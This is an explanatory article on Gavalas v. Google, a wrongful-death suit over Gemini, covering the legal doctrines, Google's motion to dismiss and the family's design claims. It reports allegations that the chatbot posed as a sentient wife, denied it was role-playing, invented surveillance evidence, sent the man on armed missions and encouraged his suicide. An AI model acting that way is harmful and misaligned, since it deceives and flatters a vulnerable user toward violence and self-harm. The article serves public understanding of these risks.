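# Gavalas v. Google: the first wrongful-death suit over Google's own Gemini chatbot

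## The lawsuit and the legal terms it turns on

*Gavalas v. Google LLC* is a civil lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025, about two months after he began talking to Gemini, Google's AI chatbot. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued on 4 March 2026 as personal representative of his son's estate. He filed the case, number 5:26-cv-01849, in the San Jose division of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists the defendants as Google LLC and its parent company, Alphabet Inc.

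The family alleges that Gemini took on the persona of a sentient "wife", drew Jonathan into a delusion and then encouraged him to end his life. A Google spokesperson said Gemini had made clear to him that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). No court has yet decided which account is right. The family wants compensation, punitive damages (money meant to punish the defendant) and a court order requiring Google to add suicide-related safety features to Gemini, according to a page on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site.

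When Jonathan started using Gemini in August 2025, it was Google's main AI product for consumers. It was a general-purpose assistant, meaning a chatbot that a company offers for many everyday tasks rather than as a friend or partner. He first used it for help with writing and shopping, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google responds to lawsuit alleging Gemini coached a man to kill himself* (2026).

The name "Gemini" covered the assistant, a tool called Gemini Live for talking to it by voice, and the underlying models that generate the words. Jonathan also subscribed to Google AI Ultra and switched on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most advanced model. VCPost's *Google Sued After AI Chatbot Allegedly Encouraged Florida Man's Death* (2026) places the turn towards a simulated romance after that upgrade, whereas Bloomberg Government places the change of tone after he began using Gemini Live.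 The difference could matter because a plaintiff who calls a product defective has to identify the product and what was wrong with its design.

### What the case is the first of

Gavalas v. Google is the first wrongful-death suit over Google's own chatbot, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the family. Bloomberg Government wrote that it "appears to be" the first to target Gemini.

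Google had already faced a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot before the Gavalas case. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, almost a year and a half earlier, alleging wrongful death over her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, as the ABA Journal recounts in *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented or famous characters. Garcia's suit rules out two broader claims about the Gavalas case. AI Law Wiki calls Gavalas the first wrongful-death suit to blame a chatbot directly for a user's death, and Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son* calls it the first to name Google as a defendant over a chatbot-related death.

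In that case, Google had invested heavily in Character Technologies, but it told reporters that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app, according to Futurism. Garcia therefore had to connect Google to another company's chatbot. The judge let her try, on the theory that Google could be liable as the maker of a component part, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. No such connection is needed for Gemini, which Google built and offered under its own name. Garcia's suit never reached a verdict against Google, because the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it and several others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

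OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had also faced suits of this kind before March 2026. Edelson PC brought the first wrongful-death case against it in August 2025, for the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine. A tally made before March 2026 by the litigation tracker Chat GPT Is Eating the World listed 13 product-liability suits over chatbots, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. On a page that also invites new clients, Edelson PC says the Gavalas case is the first to allege that a chatbot helped plan a mass-casualty attack.

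Another Gemini suit followed on 4 November 2026. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the lawyers for a 13-year-old girl allege that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide. Her claim is for personal injury rather than wrongful death.

### What the family has to prove

Joel Gavalas makes several overlapping legal claims. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google sued for Gemini's alleged role in wrongful death of Jonathan Gavalas* (2026) lists design defect, failure to warn and negligence. He also appears to bring claims under California's unfair competition law, judging by the summary of Google's response in Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

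A wrongful-death claim is a civil claim by survivors or an estate that someone's fault caused a death. It can't lead to a prison sentence, and the plaintiff generally needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The family also has to show that Google was at fault under some other rule of law, and the main candidates here are negligence and product liability.

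Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual harm. In most injury cases the duty is obvious (a driver owes one to pedestrians). It is much less clear what a company owes to an adult who confides in a general-purpose assistant, and a good part of the Gavalas case is about that.

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Under strict liability, its best-known form, a company can be liable even if it was careful. This lightens the plaintiff's burden of proof, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted in an *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2023) in a suit over a death against the device maker Medtronic. The family therefore has a strong reason to argue that Gemini is a product, and Google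 has a strong reason to deny it.

A design defect is a flaw in how a product was planned that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. It differs from a manufacturing defect, such as a bad weld on one ladder in a batch. California courts have two tests for a design defect, which the state's supreme court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker must justify the design. The family alleges that Gemini's design is defective because Google built it to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency", a phrase that Jones (2026) quotes in *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide*.

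Failure to warn is a separate claim, which alleges that a seller did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. A company can lose on this claim even if nothing was wrong with the product's design.

All of these claims also require proof of factual and proximate cause. Factual cause means that Jonathan would not have died if Google had acted differently. Proximate cause means that Google's conduct was closely enough connected to his death for the law to hold it responsible. Judges consider whether the harm was foreseeable and whether a later, independent act broke the chain of causation. Proximate cause is difficult to prove in suicide cases because courts have often treated suicide as such an act.

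### Which state's law applies

Negligence, product liability and wrongful death are matters of state law. A federal court can hear such claims when the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, but it still has to apply some state's law. Jonathan lived and died in Florida, and Google has its headquarters in California.

The only public sign of which state's law the parties think applies points to California. The family invokes that state's unfair competition law, which lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice and so may be one route to the design changes they want. According to Mealey's summary, Google replied that Joel Gavalas had alleged no basis for those claims. This is weak evidence about the rest of the suit, where the question remains open, because Google can contest a California claim without agreeing that California law also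 governs the negligence and product claims.

If neither side argues for Florida law, the court will probably apply California's. A federal court follows the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits, and California judges generally use their own state's law unless a party asks for another's and shows that the difference matters.

California and Florida law differ in at least one way that could matter a great deal. In California, a jury that finds the injured person partly at fault reduces the damages by that person's share of the fault, however large it is. Since 2023, Florida has barred people who are more than half at fault for their own harm from recovering anything in most negligence and product cases. A defendant in a suicide case may well want to argue that the person who died was more than half at fault.

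### The two federal defences

Two pieces of federal law could block these claims even if state law would otherwise allow them.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting free speech. It can also limit a private lawsuit, such as a father suing a company, because a court that orders someone to pay damages is using government power. The Supreme Court held this in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case. The dispute here is whether the amendment covers a chatbot's output, the words it generates in reply to a user.

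The other term is Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. In September 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that it barred the claims in a proposed class action accusing Google of advertising its app store as safe while it carried many cryptocurrency scam apps. The judge dismissed the case but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Outside developers had made those apps, whereas Gemini's replies to Jonathan came from Google's own model, and it is far from clear that they count as anyone else's content.

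### The motion to dismiss

Google has filed a motion to dismiss, which asks the court to end the case before any evidence comes in because the alleged facts do not support a legal claim. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, ignores legal conclusions without supporting facts, and decides whether the remaining allegations make a plausible claim. California's state courts have a close counterpart called a demurrer. In a ruling on one, the Nevada County Superior Court (2025) quoted the rule that a demurrer "tests the pleadings alone and not the evidence".

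At this stage, the judge can decide whether product liability applies to a chatbot's words and whether the First Amendment rules out the suit as the family has framed it, but not whether Gemini encouraged Jonathan to die or whether the crisis referrals Google describes were adequate. A partial exception applies to documents on which the complaint relies heavily. Because Joel Gavalas's lawyers quote from the chat logs, Google could ask the judge to read the quotations in context, but not to settle disputed facts from them.

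The judge can dismiss some claims and let others proceed. In Garcia's case, the judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress in May 2025 but allowed others, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). A judge can also dismiss a complaint and let the plaintiff file a better one. If Google loses its motion, that will not be a finding that it was at fault. The case will move on to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other.

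Published reports give different dates for Google's motion to dismiss. Mealey's refers to a "May 15 motion" in a report dated 15 May 2026. But MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) appeared at 22:31 GMT on 13 May with the filing attached, so the motion must have existed by then. The later date may be a mistake or refer to a corrected version; only the docket, the court's list of filings, would show which. Google mainly argued that the family's claims, though framed as complaints about design, are about what the chatbot said.

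The family filed their opposition in June. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026), dated 17 June, quotes their argument that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all". Google then filed a reply, which MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reported on 16 July GMT (15 July in California). A reply is normally the last brief before the judge decides a motion.

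That reply is the latest filing reported in the news as of 4 December 2026. There are no news reports of a hearing or ruling on the motion, or of an amended complaint, settlement or change of judge. However, a new hearing date or a reassignment could easily appear on the docket without being reported.

A reassignment would not be surprising, because the case began with Virginia K. DeMarchi, a magistrate judge. Magistrate judges can rule on a motion to dismiss a whole case only if all the parties consent. Otherwise a district judge has to take over.

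In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a separate suit against Google over Gemini, again with permission to amend, and the ruling is easy to mistake for one in this case. That suit was a proposed class action unrelated to Jonathan Gavalas's death. It accused the company of using the assistant to track people's private emails, chats and video calls, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

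## The family's case: Gemini's design led to the death

Joel Gavalas makes his allegations in a 42-page complaint, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. The complaint quotes his son's chats at length but leaves out full transcripts and context, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*. The public has therefore seen mostly excerpts that the family's lawyers picked. Google describes the conversations as a fantasy role play.

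### From shopping help to a romance

Jonathan was already having a hard year when he started using Gemini. His wife asked for a divorce in January 2025, and police arrested him on a domestic-violence charge over an altercation that allegedly took place the same night. He pleaded not guilty, according to legal filings that Chow (2026) found for the Time report *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*. A few months later, the couple stopped paying their mortgage.

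Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told the Miami Herald that Jonathan had no history of mental illness. He described Jonathan as a golfer and video gamer with a sarcastic wit, who went to work every day alongside his father in the family's debt-relief business. But Edelson also acknowledged an influence besides the chatbot, telling Chow that the "difficult divorce" was one reason Jonathan's conversations with Gemini became more intimate.

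The early chats were about video games, shopping and travel. According to the Miami Herald's chronology, Jonathan began talking to Gemini aloud through Gemini Live on 12 August. That night he told Gemini it was "way too real". The next day Google introduced a feature that gave Gemini full memory of earlier conversations. Two days after that, Jonathan upgraded to Google AI Ultra, at $250 a month, to get Gemini 2.5 Pro.

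These dates only partly resolve the disagreement over whether the voice tool or the new model changed the tone. Jonathan got voice, memory and the more advanced model within about four days, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell which of them mattered, though the full logs might be. For example, if the romance had already begun on 13 or 14 August, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't have started it.

The family alleges that the chatbot then took on a persona Jonathan had not asked for. Within days it was talking to him as though they were "a couple deeply in love", according to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*. Jonathan called it Xia, according to Edelson. By September it was calling him its husband and itself his "queen".

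In August, Jonathan asked Gemini whether they were role-playing. According to Chow, Gemini allegedly said no and called his question a "classic dissociation response". Dissociation is a psychiatric term for feeling detached from oneself or from reality, so the reply described a sensible doubt as a symptom.

This may be the most helpful exchange for the family's case. Jonathan asked directly, early on, and the answer is hard to reconcile with Google's description of the chats. But context is missing, and if he had earlier set up a story in which the character was supposed to insist that it was real, the answer would look much less damning.

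ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* recounts the allegation that Gemini convinced Jonathan it was a fully sentient artificial superintelligence. Google says he was reminded that he was talking to an AI, but that alone would not have contradicted his belief.

### The "missions" and the last four days

During September the romance allegedly became part of a conspiracy story in which Jonathan had to free Gemini from captivity. Gemini's replies said that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset he should cut off contact with. When he sent a photograph of an SUV's licence plate, the chatbot replied as if it had checked the registration and found that the car belonged to the agents. Peter Beck reports in Court Watch that Gemini also claimed to have hacked a file server at a Department of Homeland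 Security office in Miami.

Gemini also allegedly urged Jonathan to buy weapons "off the books". That same month, prosecutors had agreed to drop the domestic-violence charge if he met several conditions, including, according to Chow, that he have no access to weapons.

On 29 September he drove about 90 minutes to a storage centre near Miami International Airport, armed and carrying tactical gear. He believed a truck there would be carrying a humanoid robot that was to become Gemini's body. Gemini had allegedly told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the truck and leave no witnesses. The truck never came. According to Beck, Gemini then called off the mission, telling him that Homeland Security had detected him, and he drove home.

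Edelson thinks this episode makes the case "markedly different" because, he told Chow, "Gemini was sending Jonathan on real world missions". The robot was fictional, but the companies and places Gemini named were real, and Jonathan went there armed. By the family's account, nobody was hurt only because there was no truck to attack. The published excerpts can't show whether he would have gone through with it.

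Gemini also named Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as a target and called him "the architect of your pain". On 1 October the chatbot allegedly sent Jonathan back to the storage centre, this time for a medical mannequin that it described as its body. He tried to get in, but that mission failed too.

The family alleges that Gemini began encouraging Jonathan to kill himself after the attack failed, which Mealey's *Father Claims Gemini Encouraged Son's Delusion, Suicide* (2026) describes as a switch of tactics. The chatbot allegedly presented his death as a "transference", a way to leave his body and join it in a virtual world. Jonathan wrote that he was terrified of dying. The family alleges that Gemini kept encouraging him, whereas Google says it referred him to a crisis line several times, including in one of their last exchanges. Jonathan died at home in Jupiter on 2 October.

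The complaint, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, calls this period a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide". The romance had begun about six weeks earlier. A safeguard that could recognise a growing delusion would have had much longer to act than one that detected only explicit talk of violence or suicide, which might have had just those few days.

### How the design allegedly harmed him

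To win on design defect, the family has to trace Gemini's replies to Google's decisions about the product as a whole. Their lawyers therefore argue that Gemini's behaviour was the expected result of how Google built and trained the chatbot, and "was not a malfunction". By contrast, Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but "are not perfect".

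The lawyers' most distinctive allegation, quoted by CBS News, is that Google designed Gemini to "never break character" and to treat a user's distress as "a storytelling opportunity rather than a safety crisis". They also say that Google put "instruction following" ahead of safety in the premium version, according to the Miami Herald.

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. Once that conversation includes a marriage and a government conspiracy, the model can easily continue the story unless its training or a separate safeguard interrupts it. In Jonathan's case, events that should have ended the story allegedly became part of it. The missing truck became evidence that the agents had found him, and his fear of dying became something for the couple to face together.

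A tendency to follow instructions could explain why Gemini kept up a character after Jonathan began responding to it as a wife. But the family also says he never asked for the persona, and instruction following can't easily explain why it appeared in the first place. For that, the family needs another explanation, such as a design that rewards intimacy.

The family's lawyers say Google could have made Gemini refuse any chat involving self-harm and shut down completely when a user shows signs of psychosis or delusion, two of their proposed changes listed in Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. A hard shutdown would have ended the character regardless of how the model was trained. But Google would have to detect delusion from text or speech alone. A false alarm could cut off a novelist in the middle of a scene, and a correct one could leave a frightened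 person with nobody to talk to. Under the risk-benefit test from *Barker*, a jury would weigh those drawbacks against the danger of Gemini's existing design.

The second feature the lawyers blame is emotional mirroring, in which a chatbot's replies reflect the feeling in a user's messages. The complaint pairs this with "sycophantic flattery" and "confident hallucinations", according to Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

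The licence-plate exchange shows how these could have worked together on Jonathan. He sent the photograph because he was suspicious, and Gemini allegedly replied, "Your instincts were correct." The reply gave him both agreement and what looked like evidence. When he later said he was afraid to die, it allegedly answered, "We'll be scared together", whereas a friend or relative would have tried to stop him.

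The obvious alternative would be a model that questions such beliefs. The changes the family's lawyers reportedly want are less direct. According to the ABA Journal, they want Google to warn users that Gemini can contribute to psychosis and delusion, and they fault it for not building alerts for psychosis and suicidal thoughts. A warning might have helped Jonathan in mid-August, when he still found the chatbot "creepy". But by late September, according to the family, he no longer had a steady sense of what was real, and a warning would probably have done little.

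Memory matters to the family's theory because it could have kept the story going from one day to the next. The family says that Gemini's features let it sustain immersive narratives for weeks and make it seem sentient. Without memory, Jonathan could have opened a new chat that had no record of Xia or the agents.

The fullest explanation of the danger comes not from the complaint but from Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology. She told Chow that Google's decision to make memory automatic and persistent in August 2025 was a potential factor, and that safeguards seem to become "more fragile" the longer a conversation goes on. Her comments are a reason to look into the feature, but she was speaking about chatbots in general and did not claim to know how memory affected these chats.

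The case against the voice tool is similar. Gemini Live detects emotion in the user's voice and responds to it, and Jonathan made his "way too real" remark on the night he first used it. The timing fits the claim that the voice made Gemini seem like a person. However, he also called it "creepy", so his first reaction was at least partly alarm.

Press accounts of the lawyers' proposals don't describe a specific alternative design for either memory or voice. Possible alternatives include leaving memory off unless the user turns it on, clearing it after an alarm about self-harm, or giving the voice a flatter tone. Under *Barker*, the lack of a specific alternative does not defeat the claim, because Google would have to justify its design. But jurors would still consider whether a safer version was feasible, and the family will need to offer them one.

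The lawyers allege that Google designed all of these features to increase engagement, the time and attention that users give to a product. According to Jones, they say Google encouraged emotional dependency in an effort to dominate the market. On this theory, Gemini kept Jonathan talking because Google had built it to, and each hour he spent with it made him more dependent. The proposed alternative is to put users' safety before engagement. That principle is hard to oppose, but it is much vaguer than a shutdown rule, and a judge would struggle to turn it into an order.

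The engagement claim also has the least public evidence behind it. Chat logs can show that Gemini flattered Jonathan or stayed in character, but not why. Only discovery could reveal the reasons, through documents such as records of what the company rewarded in training and which metrics its managers tracked.

CBS News quotes the complaint as saying that Jonathan subscribed to Google AI Ultra for "true AI companionship", but doesn't make clear whether the words were Google's, the chatbot's or his own. If Google used them to sell the subscription, the company will find it harder to argue that it offered him only a general-purpose assistant.

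### What Google allegedly knew

Google's systems attached 38 "sensitive query" flags to Jonathan's account, according to the complaint. Chow reports that messages about self-harm and violence triggered them, and the Miami Herald says they came within five weeks. The family alleges that Google never restricted the account, even after Jonathan uploaded photographs of weapons and a video of himself crying and declaring his love for the chatbot.

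The lawyers also write that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that "no human ever intervened". The first claim seems to conflict with the 38 flags, but it could still be true if a "sensitive query" flag was only a label that software added to a message, without affecting the conversation or alerting staff. If the flags did trigger a response, such as the crisis-line referrals that Google describes, the claim that Jonathan had "no safeguards at all", which Fortune (2026) quotes from the complaint, would be wrong.

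It is also unclear whether any of the chats went to human reviewers, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). If an employee read the messages and left the account open, that would be strong evidence against Google, whereas 38 automatic labels that nobody read would show a gap in its procedures. Whether even those labels made Jonathan's death foreseeable is a separate legal question.

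The family also makes a broader allegation, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly: while promising the public safety, Google was aware of Gemini's dangers and added to them with design choices that encouraged users to become emotionally attached. Gadget Review dates the alleged knowledge to 2024, well before Jonathan opened the app. If true, this would support both the failure-to-warn claim and the demand for punitive damages, because Google would have kept selling Gemini as safe while knowing it was dangerous.

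Some outside criticism suggests that Google may not have looked for the danger. Joseph Miller, who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Chow that for Gemini 2.5 "there was no testing about manipulation or psychosis". Google also took more than a month after releasing that model in March 2025 to publish details of its safety tests, and 60 British parliamentarians signed an open protest letter organised by PauseAI UK. Miller is a campaigner and has not seen Google's private records. If he is right, it would be harder to prove that Google knew about the danger but easier to argue that it should have known, which is enough for a failure-to-warn claim.

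Edelson told the Associated Press that the way AI companies respond to such cases shows "how insignificant these deaths are" to them, and he predicted to Chow that the defence in every case would be "a 'blame the victim' thing". He also called Jonathan's death "the canary in the coal mine", meaning that other people going through a hard time could be drawn in as Jonathan was. His argument depends on this, since a defect has to be in everyone's Gemini. But one death can't show how often Gemini behaves like this.

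### Courting ChatGPT's users

In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that many critics had accused of flattering users and feeding their delusions. Within days, according to Gadget Review, Google launched promotional prices and a feature for importing old chats, to draw ChatGPT users to Gemini. The family's complaint alleges that Google was taking advantage of a competitor's safety measure to win customers for a dangerous product.

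Jonathan had been dead for more than four months by then, so the promotion can't have contributed to his death, and it isn't direct evidence of what Google knew while he was alive. It may also have been ordinary competition, since companies routinely court a competitor's unhappy customers. In its announcement, OpenAI stressed how few people still used GPT-4o.

The allegation could help the family show that the danger is continuing, which is relevant to an order changing Gemini for other users. People who were attached to GPT-4o might be unusually vulnerable to another chatbot with a warm persona, and an import feature would let them bring the history of that relationship. The family may also cite the allegation as a sign of Google's attitude when asking for punitive damages, but its value there is limited. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that such damages should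 punish the conduct that harmed the plaintiff, and the conduct in this allegation did not harm Jonathan.

### The claims and what the family wants

Press reports name six claims: design defect, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, a survival claim and a violation of California's unfair competition law. Mealey's lists the last three. The complaint may number the claims differently, since lawyers often plead design defect and failure to warn twice, once under strict liability and once as negligence. Most of these claims also appear in the suit Edelson PC brought against OpenAI over the death of Adam Raine.

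A survival claim is one that the dead person could have brought and that passes to his estate, while a wrongful-death claim compensates relatives for their own loss. According to Chow, Joel Gavalas is seeking both kinds of damages, for his son's pain and suffering and for the loss of his son's companionship. He has also asked for a jury trial.

The survival claim also matters because California allows punitive damages on it but not on a wrongful-death claim. To get them, the plaintiff must show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Florida's wrongful-death statute ends a person's own injury claim if the injury killed them, so if the court applied Florida law, the family could lose the part of the case about what Jonathan himself went through.

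On the unfair-competition claim, a private plaintiff can get only the return of money and a court order, not damages. To bring the claim, the plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice being challenged. The family may be relying on Jonathan's $250-a-month subscription as that loss.

The lawyers want the court to make Google "fix a product" that they say will otherwise keep pushing vulnerable users towards violence and suicide. Such an order might be the hardest remedy to win, even if the family proves everything else. Federal courts normally order a defendant to change its future conduct only if the plaintiff is likely to be harmed without the order. Jonathan can't be harmed again, and nothing in the press coverage suggests that his father uses Gemini.

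Google has changed some of Gemini's safeguards on its own. It announced that Gemini would direct users to a support hotline when a conversation suggests they may be in crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. That falls well short of what the family is asking for. Google says Jonathan received such referrals many times, and the family objects that the conversation continued anyway.

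The family can't use the update to prove that the earlier Gemini was defective. Federal evidence rules bar using later safety improvements this way, so that companies have no reason to delay them. But if Google argued that stronger safeguards were impossible in 2025, the judge could let the jury hear about the update.

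## Google's case: the suit is about words from a general assistant

Google responded to the suit publicly with a short account of what happened between Gemini and Jonathan. In court, it has argued that the family would have no case even if every fact they allege were true.

### Google's account of the conversations

In its blog statement, Google made only two claims about Jonathan's own chats: Gemini "clarified that it was AI", and it referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". The rest is about Gemini in general. Google says it designed the chatbot not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It also says it works closely with medical and mental health professionals on safeguards meant to guide people to professional support when they express distress or bring up self-harm.

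If this is accurate, Google has a serious answer to the negligence claim. It can say that it foresaw the danger, took expert advice and built a safeguard that repeatedly worked as intended for an adult who was free to call the number.

Google's statement leaves out important details, such as how many referrals Gemini made, when it made them, and whether it dropped the story when it did. Enterprise AI World reports an allegation that Gemini activated no safety tools and gave no hotline referral. The allegation appears in a passage about the chat staying open in the hours after Jonathan's death. It is compatible with Google's account if it covers only those hours, but if it covers the whole two months, one side is wrong, and it should be possible to tell which from the logs.

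Edelson responded angrily to Google's remark that AI models "are not perfect," comparing it to what someone might say after giving out a bad recipe for kung pao chicken, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune. But the remark concedes very little legally, because a product can be imperfect without being defective, and Google did not say that Gemini had failed in Jonathan's case.

Enterprise AI World reported that a Google spokesperson called the conversations part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. This is the outlet's paraphrase, and the coverage of the suit doesn't seem to include a direct quotation. Google's blog statement doesn't mention role-play, and the spokesperson's quotes in the Guardian story, as extracted on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, closely follow that statement. It is safer to treat role-play as something a spokesperson reportedly said than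 as a position Google has taken in court.

Google would have good reasons to take that position. Many people use chatbots for interactive stories, and a chatbot that stays in character for someone who wants a story is working as intended. Its declarations of love would then be fiction, not lies. Google could also argue that Jonathan, as a co-author of the story, was partly at fault. But it would have to explain the exchange in which Gemini allegedly told him that they were not role-playing, and show that he still understood the story as fiction by late September, when he drove to the storage centre armed.

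### The argument for dismissal

According to MLex's summary of the motion, Google's lawyers begin by arguing that the family's claims rest on Gemini's output, even though the complaint contains various allegations about design.

If Gemini had remembered every conversation, used the same warm voice and never dropped its persona, but had talked to Jonathan only about video games, nobody would have sued. The alleged harm came from replies that he took to mean that agents were watching him, that Gemini was his wife, and that he could join her by dying. In Google's view, the family's lawyers have described a complaint about content as one about design because content is much harder to sue over.

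But the thought experiment doesn't settle the matter. A design can be dangerous because of the kind of output it makes likely. The family alleges that Google built Gemini to stay in character whatever state the user was in. That complaint is about a general tendency, which could have led to many different sentences.

Google then argues that product liability doesn't cover output. Judges developed that law for tangible products, and Google says it fits badly with "intangible ideas and their effect on listeners", in MLex's words. Unlike a collapsing ladder, an idea can hurt people only if they understand and respond to it, and the same sentence may frighten one reader and bore another. Under the *Barker* tests, jurors would have to decide how safe an ordinary consumer expects a conversation to be, or whether the benefits of a story outweigh its risks. Google can reasonably say that jurors would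 have no sound way to decide either question.

Mealey's reports a related objection, that a chatbot's outputs are "dynamic". Gemini composes each reply in response to the user, so its replies to Jonathan did not exist when Google released the model, and they depended on what he had told it. If the alleged defect is in the replies, Google can argue that a jury has no common design to examine. The family's best response is probably that the trained model already existed at release, as did any tendency it had to go along with a delusion.

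Google's motion makes only modest use of the First Amendment. According to MLex, Google says that claims like these have consistently failed under product liability law, which spares courts the "difficult" constitutional questions that would otherwise arise. If the judge agrees, she can dismiss the product claims without ruling that Gemini's output is protected speech. This approach is sensible because federal judges generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, but it relies on earlier cases being as consistent as Google says.

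Last, Google argues that Joel Gavalas has alleged no basis for his claims under California's unfair competition law. Press reports don't give its reasons, but two are easy to guess. A plaintiff who calls a business practice unlawful has to identify another law that the business broke, and if the product claims fail, the family may have little left to cite. Google could also deny that Jonathan lost money because of the alleged practice, since he received the subscription he paid for.

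### What the July reply adds

Google said in its reply brief that the family can't base a tort claim on an alleged "hazard" in the words and ideas people exchange with a general-purpose AI model, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case over Florida* (2026). A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. Torts include negligence as well as product liability, so this argument is broader than the argument that output is not a product. The family could lose on product liability and still pursue negligence, because a plaintiff can sue over careless conduct whether or not a product was involved. If the judge accepts the argument about words and ideas, the negligence claim fails too, and the wrongful-death claim would probably fail with it.

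The family can respond that they object to Gemini's lack of a mechanism that would have ended the conversation. Google answers that choosing when Gemini should refuse to respond is an editorial judgment, like a newspaper editor's choice of what to leave out. Reasonable people would disagree about whether Gemini should write a suicide scene for a novelist, discuss *Romeo and Juliet* with a pupil, or keep talking to a widower who says he doesn't want to go on. Google's position is that a court should not make those decisions for everyone.

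One difficulty for Google is that, as far as anyone outside the company knows, no editor looked at Jonathan's chats and chose to let them continue. In a brief for a separate case, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) offered a possible answer, arguing that algorithms are tools people use to carry out editorial judgments. By that reasoning, Google's staff would exercise their judgment when they write the rules and train Gemini, and the software would then apply it to conversations nobody reads. But the brief supports Google only by analogy, because CCIA was writing about websites that rank and moderate other people's material, while a chatbot composes its own.

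This argument is also in some tension with Google's public statement that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm. If Gemini did so anyway, its replies went against Google's own policy, and it seems odd to defend them as Google's editorial judgment. Google's best response is that the judgment lies in how cautious to make the system, and that a company that allows dark fiction has to accept missing some real emergencies.

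That is a fairly good defence of not building a hard shutdown. It does much less to explain what happened after Google's systems allegedly flagged Jonathan's account 38 times. Whether an employee should look at a flagged account is more a question of ordinary safety procedure than of editing.

The family's lawyers say in their June brief, quoted by MLex, that the First Amendment doesn't protect "non-human, computer-generated outputs". Google's remaining argument, made in reply, is that the amendment's protections extend beyond speakers. On this view, it doesn't matter whether Gemini can speak in any legal sense, because the right belongs to the person reading or listening. Google and Character.AI made the same argument in the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, writing that the amendment protects listeners' right "to receive speech regardless of its source", according to MLex's *Character.ai,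 Google files replies to dismiss US case over teen suicide* (2025).

Jonathan was the listener in this case, and his estate is suing, so Google has to rely on the interests of its other users. Character Technologies did so openly in the Setzer case, saying the suit threatened the rights of "millions of C.AI users", as quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

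Some people with no stake in Google's defence share the worry. Becca Branum works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, which signed a brief in one of the earlier chatbot cases. She said that leaving chatbot output unprotected would allow "any manner of viewpoint based restrictions" on what people can get from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. A government could, for instance, forbid chatbots to criticise its policies. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, rejected the idea, saying that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. His objection is a reason to doubt that there is a speaker, but it doesn't rebut the argument about listeners.

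Google also warned, in MLex's summary, of "forced censorship" of the use of "expressive tools like Gemini". The warning has a basis in the changes that the family's lawyers have proposed. A court order requiring Gemini to refuse every chat involving self-harm would stop much lawful conversation, including some with people trying to understand a relative's death. Google has since strengthened Gemini's crisis referrals voluntarily, KQED reported, so it evidently accepts safeguards in principle but objects to a court imposing them, whether by a direct order or through damages large enough to have the same effect.

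### Why Google stresses that Gemini is general-purpose

People also use Gemini to write cover letters, plan holidays, practise a language and draft thrillers. A rule that made Google liable for dangerous ideas in Gemini's output would affect all these uses, and Google wants the judge to think about them as well as about Jonathan.

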